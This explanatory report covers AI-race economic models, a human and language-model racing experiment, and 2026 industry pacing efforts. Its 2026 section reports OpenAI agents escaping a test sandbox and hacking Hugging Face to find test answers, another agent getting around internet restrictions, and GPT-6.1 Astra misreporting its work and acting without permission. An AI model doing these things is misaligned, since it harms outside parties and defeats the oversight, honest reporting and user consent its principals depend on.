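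How much of the racing the contest causes depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the last 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight, relative to the danger it counts, as it would if it counted all the danger.

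The order of removal matters less for pace. Removing the contest adds 37 of the 51 months between racing and the common rule if it is done first, and about 32 if it is done second. Either way, the contest accounts for most of the extra speed in this example.

### What the 69 months depend on

Gan assumed the racing speed and fitted the strength of the contest to it, so these figures do not measure how much racing speeds up AI. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. Gan then chose the strength of the contest that would make three racing laboratories spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The model illustrates how the two forces could combine to produce a fast race, but it is not evidence that they do.

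The fitted contest implies that a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Nobody has estimated this number from real markets. If the contest is half as decisive, the racing laboratories take 29 months instead of 18. Google's quick recovery in 2026 suggests that a lead can disappear within months, which would make a head start less valuable. But the prize at the end of a takeoff period may be quite different from leadership in today's market.

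The common rule's figure of 69 months depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the coordinated research share rises to 0.72 percent, for which the formula gives about 48 months. The contest also matters less, and removing it closes 69 percent of the gap in risk if done first and 20 percent if done second. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, the model cannot be fitted to the assumed speed, because impatience and the hazard externality alone push laboratories past it. Someone who thinks the danger is small should therefore expect laboratories to move fast even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these are for AI in general, and the risk during a very fast takeoff should be higher.

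The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. In this model, slowing down leaves the world exposed to a dangerous AI for longer, and each month of exposure is riskier in a short takeoff.

Two other assumptions in the model probably affect the gap in opposite directions. The laboratories earn nothing from customers during the takeoff and discount future profits at only 3 percent a year, so they are willing to wait almost six years. Real companies that owe money to investors would agree on a faster pace, which would narrow the gap. The model also assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not the laboratories race. Fear of rivals has very likely contributed to the spending on chips and data centres since 2023, so the model omits the best-supported effect of rivalry. If compute grew more slowly without a race, the coordinated laboratories would take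 even longer, which would widen the gap.

The effect of adding laboratories also depends on the assumptions. Each new laboratory in the table has its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided a fixed pool. Gan also assumed that the total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, laboratories may spend a smaller share on research in a race of four or more than in a race of three, although the total risk still rises.

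### Openness and restraint by one laboratory

Full openness removes the race in Gan's model. If every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead. Each laboratory also has to consider all the danger its work adds, because its research moves all of them forward. The laboratories then slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. Real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave out some research and also reach foreign competitors.

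This need not contradict the older model's finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In the older model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, and a company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. In Gan's, teams receive everything their rivals have discovered, so a company has less reason to pay for a result that its rival will soon have too.

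Gan's model leaves out the main way openness speeds up research, which is by making laboratories' research more productive. In the model, the shared frontier advances according to the laboratories' average research share, so three laboratories that publish everything move no faster than one working alone. The model therefore cannot show whether the productivity gains from sharing would outweigh the weaker motive to race.

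Restraint by a single laboratory changes little. If one slows to the research share set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. By the formula, the first of them would still finish in about 20 months, delaying the frontier by two months. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as under a common rule. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: a firm that credibly commits to slower, safer development leads its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals may also slow down, but when firms are nearly equal, they do so only if the prize is large enough compared with what each firm will own in any case. Otherwise they speed up.

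Requiring more safety research can make AI arrive earlier. When the share of compute required for safety research rises to 25 percent, the racing laboratories put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the takeoff period shrinks to about 16 months. An agreement on safety audits that does not limit speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, would leave the incentive to race in place.

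### When firms might slow down by themselves

The laboratories in these models choose a speed once and keep to it. Firms that can watch each other and respond have more ways to avoid a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms speed up, pause and resume at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is a risk only while the best AI is ahead of that knowledge. Profits grow as both firms improve, but each firm loses when its rival improves.

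If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they advance only as fast as safety knowledge, and a firm that has got ahead pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can persist, so two identical industries might behave differently depending on what the firms expect of each other. Restraint becomes easier when safety knowledge advances faster or when firms care more about future profits.

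Suppose that racing at full speed raises both firms' profits by 6 percent a year, and that pacing development to match safety knowledge, which advances half as fast, raises them by 3 percent. If being ahead of safety knowledge carries a constant risk, both firms are better off pacing once that risk exceeds 3 percent a year. Each firm must still resist the temptation to take a lead while the other waits. This is easier if its rival would notice quickly, so a long delay between building a model and revealing it makes restraint harder to sustain.

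In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at a fixed speed until they stop permanently, so rivalry can only affect how far they go. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the race always ends by the point where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. The firms also go at least as far as a monopolist would. In several examples these two limits are close together, so rivalry adds little to the final level of capability when each firm can immediately see the other stop.

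The result changes when detection is slow. A firm that stops may then see its rival carry on for months, and if detection is slow enough, both may race until a disaster happens. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

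Both papers imply that firms could slow down without a government making them, but for different reasons. A firm that can reverse its pause takes little risk, because it can start again if its rival does not cooperate, but a firm that stops permanently has to trust that its rival will follow. A real pause in training is probably only partly reversible, because a laboratory can restart its computers but may not get back the researchers or customers it lost in the meantime.

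Competition can also slow companies down directly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage may cause firms to release AI too early, but firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Google, for instance, released Bard only after ChatGPT had shown that the public would put up with a chatbot's mistakes. Tan (2025) was less hopeful in *The Suicide Region*, arguing that the race to AGI can stop only if developers themselves bear the losses if it ends in ruin.

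### A race between volunteers

All these models assume that firms calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a race by recruiting 471 volunteers online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each volunteer ran an imaginary company and competed against one other person:

1. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
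2. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did.
3. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead won 100 points, or both got 50 if they were level.
4. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

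Players' expected scores depended heavily on the risk of a setback. If both chose Unsafe for nine rounds, each would have 68 points before any setback. Allowing for setbacks, each would average about 61 points if the maximum risk was 10 percent and 7 points if it was 90 percent. If both always chose Safe, each would get 59 points for certain.

The researchers had registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people who liked risk in a separate test to choose Unsafe more often, but found no clear relationship. Players did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first players had behaved.

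The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that people copied a rival's risky move. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 2.3 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The effect was smaller, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a regression that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that were risky from the start.

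The evidence that players took more risk when they were behind is weaker, although this finding gave the paper its title. The effect appeared after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and it was statistically significant in one version of the full regression (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.11). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that being behind slightly reduced risk-taking.

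The rules may also have produced this pattern even if players had no fear of losing. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe without risk and earn 1.4 more points per round. In a real market, a dangerous product can ruin a company whether or not it leads.

The experiment shows how people responded to different risks and to each other's moves, but every player had a rival, so it doesn't show how they would have behaved alone. This is its largest gap on the question of pace. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds, so they moved about 28 percent faster than if they had always chosen Safe. Some would surely have chosen Unsafe without a competitor, because it paid more in every round.

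### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a group that included both researchers repeated the game with language models as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 sets of choices from each of seven models with those of the 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
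| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

A seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. People varied much more than the models did, a larger difference that the averages hide. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play and found people in every one, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but GPT-5-nano responded more to the distance between the players.

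The group also ran races with three to five players and found that risk-taking did not steadily rise or fall as players were added. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, much as the volunteers' results would suggest. The effect of falling behind reversed when the model was told to play an executive who was comfortable with risk. It then chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

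Some of the models probably also failed to understand the game. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may have done better. Telling the same game as a different story changed Qwen's choices by up to 34 percentage points, whereas a firm's incentives do not depend on how they are described. These results are useful for studying language models, but they cannot replace evidence about people or companies.

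### How far volunteers resemble firms

Like the leaders of AI companies, the volunteers had to choose between speed and safety without knowing what a rival would do next. Their tendency to respond to a rival's moves also fits Google's release of Bard and OpenAI's code red.

Other evidence fits less well. Facebook largely gave up on Go after falling behind. The volunteers could not do this, because the game kept them in the race until it ended. DeepMind kept working quickly on Go when it was far ahead. And in the LM Arena data, a stronger rival did not predict a larger improvement in a company's next model. Companies may find it easier to copy a rival's decision to release something than to copy its progress. In the experiment, copying a rival's choice of Unsafe brought the same gain, because anyone who chose Unsafe moved forward by half a step more.

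A volunteer also decides alone, within minutes, and risks only a small payment. At a company, managers, engineers and a board have months to consider a decision and may disagree. That could make companies more careful, or more competitive if their investors and staff reward winning. Companies also face more than one rival, depend on their reputations and can harm people outside the race, and the game included none of these conditions. The experiment therefore provides modest evidence that people tend to match a competitor's risks, but not reliable numbers for AI companies.

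A better experiment would add a group of players who work toward the same goal without a rival, for the same pay per step. The difference in speed between the two groups would be a direct estimate of how much racing adds, at least for volunteers.

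## The attempts to slow down together, 2026

In several models of an AI race, the firms would all gain by slowing down together, but each would lose by slowing down alone. In 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies said they were in roughly this position and asked for a slower pace. Their companies' actions since then are only a partial test of whether rivals can slow down when they say they want to, because the companies choose what to reveal about their internal work and only a few months have passed.

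### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first pause

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. They used a previously unknown software flaw to escape and attacked Hugging Face because they had concluded it might hold the answers, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

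Other companies soon reported similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. The companies therefore had much the same reason for caution at about the same time, so if two slowed down, one was not necessarily responding to the other.

Also in July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 people. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not call for a pause, and the statement commits no company to anything. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google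 thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

OpenAI then slowed some of its own work. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. New monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*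 (2026). Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*).

Customers noticed little at first. 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman still expected new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, sixteen days after the announcement. OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked when the two weeks had begun, according to *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Some readers quoted by 刘 suspected that laboratories might start using safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly, and outsiders cannot rule this out.

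### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. By pacing he did not mean halting training. He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. He proposed three steps:

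1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which a company can complete without slowing down. The later steps, which limit speed, depend on other companies and on governments.

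Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a version of the proposal within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Outlook India judged in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

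A slowdown of the kind Musk described would affect public releases but not internal capability.

### The cancelled model and the White House Accord

OpenAI paused training again in September, this time on its most capable models, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. On 28 September the company cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

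Altman called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. That seems right, since an agent that misreports its own work is a poor product, and a company that cared only about its customers might have cancelled it too. OpenAI planned to train the same base model further, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, using President Trump's new name for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight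 that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Accord is not legally enforceable, although according to its text, its terms might later become law. It sets no limit on how fast a company may train or release models, and Gan's model implies that an agreement of this kind would not slow the race. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

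### Proposals for a speed limit

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised that concrete proposals for pacing would come "soon". Pachocki made one on 22 November, suggesting that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

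Developers could easily get round a limit on perplexity alone, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. Pachocki acknowledged that his limits would need other measurements too.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman also called for shared limits, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. They added that OpenAI's September pause had hurt its competitive position (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a law that would include a limit on how fast AI could improve itself.

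He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident had prompted the delay. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and setting up more secure computing clusters. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new advanced models, but other reports of the essay mention only the training delay.

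### Tests, government orders and agreements

The known delays of 2026 had different causes.

| Delay | Immediate cause | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models, June | Government order | 19 days |
| OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 | Government request | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Security incident and signs of hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
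| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | Another security incident | Unclear |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Safety tests | Until GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November | Higher internal standards | At least six weeks |

The first two rows come from an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, which reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its models. Such action stops customers from using a model, but the company can continue its research. There may have been other cases. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for the government to review new models, but the administration has not published the details. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release them.

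No known delay resulted from an agreement among rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed work on their own models for reasons that would have applied whether or not other companies slowed down.

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *TIME* that they made little sense if competitors were going ahead at full speed. This is strong evidence that rivalry can weaken a promise to slow down. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited the decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

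Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic voluntarily postponed a model. Such a delay may slow research as much as a promised one, but rivals cannot plan around it because the company can change its mind at any time. Some companies now make conditional offers instead. Lawfare quotes one market leader as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

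Releases show little sign of a joint slowdown. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta released no flagship models in August. OpenAI's pause may have contributed, but the gap was not long for Anthropic, and all four companies released models in the first week of September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the Accord. By 17 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

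### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. An agreement to hold back better products could break this law even if the companies' motive was safety. Amodei therefore asked the government for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss limits on the pace of development. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to a Wired report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*.

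According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The companies' releases over the next two months make such an agreement seem unlikely. The lawsuit could still discourage executives from discussing a slowdown, since even a weak case costs money and may force companies to hand over internal documents.

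The two main proposals for reducing this risk are for Congress to exempt safety agreements from antitrust law and for regulators to explain in advance which agreements they would accept. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. An exemption might protect companies that used safety as an excuse to avoid competing. Guidance is easier to withdraw if this happens, but it would not stop private lawsuits like the one in September.

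Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for an antitrust waiver, and the companies have gone ahead with some of it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body to set safety standards by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Testing standards are generally less likely to violate antitrust law than limits on what companies may build. Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down alone, so it cannot explain why most have not.

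### China

Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and at the signing of the Accord he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China may take the lead. Amodei proposed pairing a slowdown with stricter controls on chip exports, so that Chinese companies could not use the time to catch up. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global rule-making.

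The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* pointed out the tension in asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It applied a two-country race model developed by KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. This outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. On that view, giving China evidence of dangerous incidents would help more than export controls. The White House has taken a small step in this direction by arranging a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei praised.

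How long America could delay without falling behind depends on the size of its lead over China. According to Mathur, Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up a fairly small part of it. But Raschka's comparison put the best Chinese open model only about three months behind in early December, so the same delay would use up nearly half the lead.

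### Investors

Companies that need to raise money have another reason not to slow down. In August, OpenAI's investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, according to 刘. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its public offering on 19 November, the largest on record, and OpenAI has reportedly put off its own until 2027.

Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its offering. This shows that a newly listed company can tell shareholders about a costly delay, but not that it would have done so while still trying to sell them shares. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence on this point, because it announced both while losing money and expecting to raise more.

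### Checking that rivals keep their word

A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. The New Indian Express compared the problem with nuclear arms control. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance, and later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. But from the outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

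Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can sustain restraint more easily when each quickly notices what the other is doing. Evaluators could help companies notice sooner if they were free to tell them that another laboratory had broken a limit, but there is no agreed limit yet for evaluators to check.

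The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A rival might reasonably hesitate to rely on an evaluator chosen and paid by the company being evaluated.

### Whether restraint helps the leaders

The American Conservative argued that pacing would create a cartel, because established companies could afford audits and evaluators while newcomers could not. The Accenture contract gives some idea of the cost. Its $200 million a year would be less than half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, but it could ruin a start-up. However, Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier companies, so most start-ups would not face these costs until they were much larger.

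In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A speed limit shared by all companies does tend to preserve their current ranking. But Altman and Musk supported the idea while their companies were behind, and a company that is behind has its own reason to want the leader to slow down, so support from either side is weak evidence of sincerity.

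The companies have not acted much like a cartel so far. A cartel restricts supply to keep prices up, but OpenAI halved some of its prices in September, and all the main companies kept releasing models. Anthropic's delay in training puts it at a disadvantage unless its rivals delay too. The cartel argument applies better to the rules the companies might agree on later.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) made nearly the opposite criticism, that Anthropic is still racing. Amodei's strategy is to lead the market so that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thought the influence on other companies didn't justify the faster pace, because he considered even Anthropic's practices inadequate and believed a company could set an example from second place.

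### How much the delays could slow the frontier

Six weeks is a meaningful delay at the current pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, moving the whole frontier back by six weeks would make the longest tasks models can handle on any given date about 23 percent shorter, for example about 21 hours instead of 27.

But a delay by one company slows the frontier only until a rival takes the lead. If Anthropic is a month ahead of OpenAI and waits six weeks, the delay sets the frontier back by at most a month, and OpenAI takes the lead. The delay applies to pretraining, so Anthropic could keep improving its existing models in the meantime. Any effect will probably not appear in public models until 2027.

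Cooperation came closest to being tested after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. Within about seven weeks, both companies had released stronger models. Anthropic's delay in training may have been a partial response to OpenAI's pauses, but Amodei presented it as a higher standard Anthropic had set for itself. So far, companies have delayed their models by weeks because of their own tests or incidents, but there is no clear case of one company slowing down because another did.
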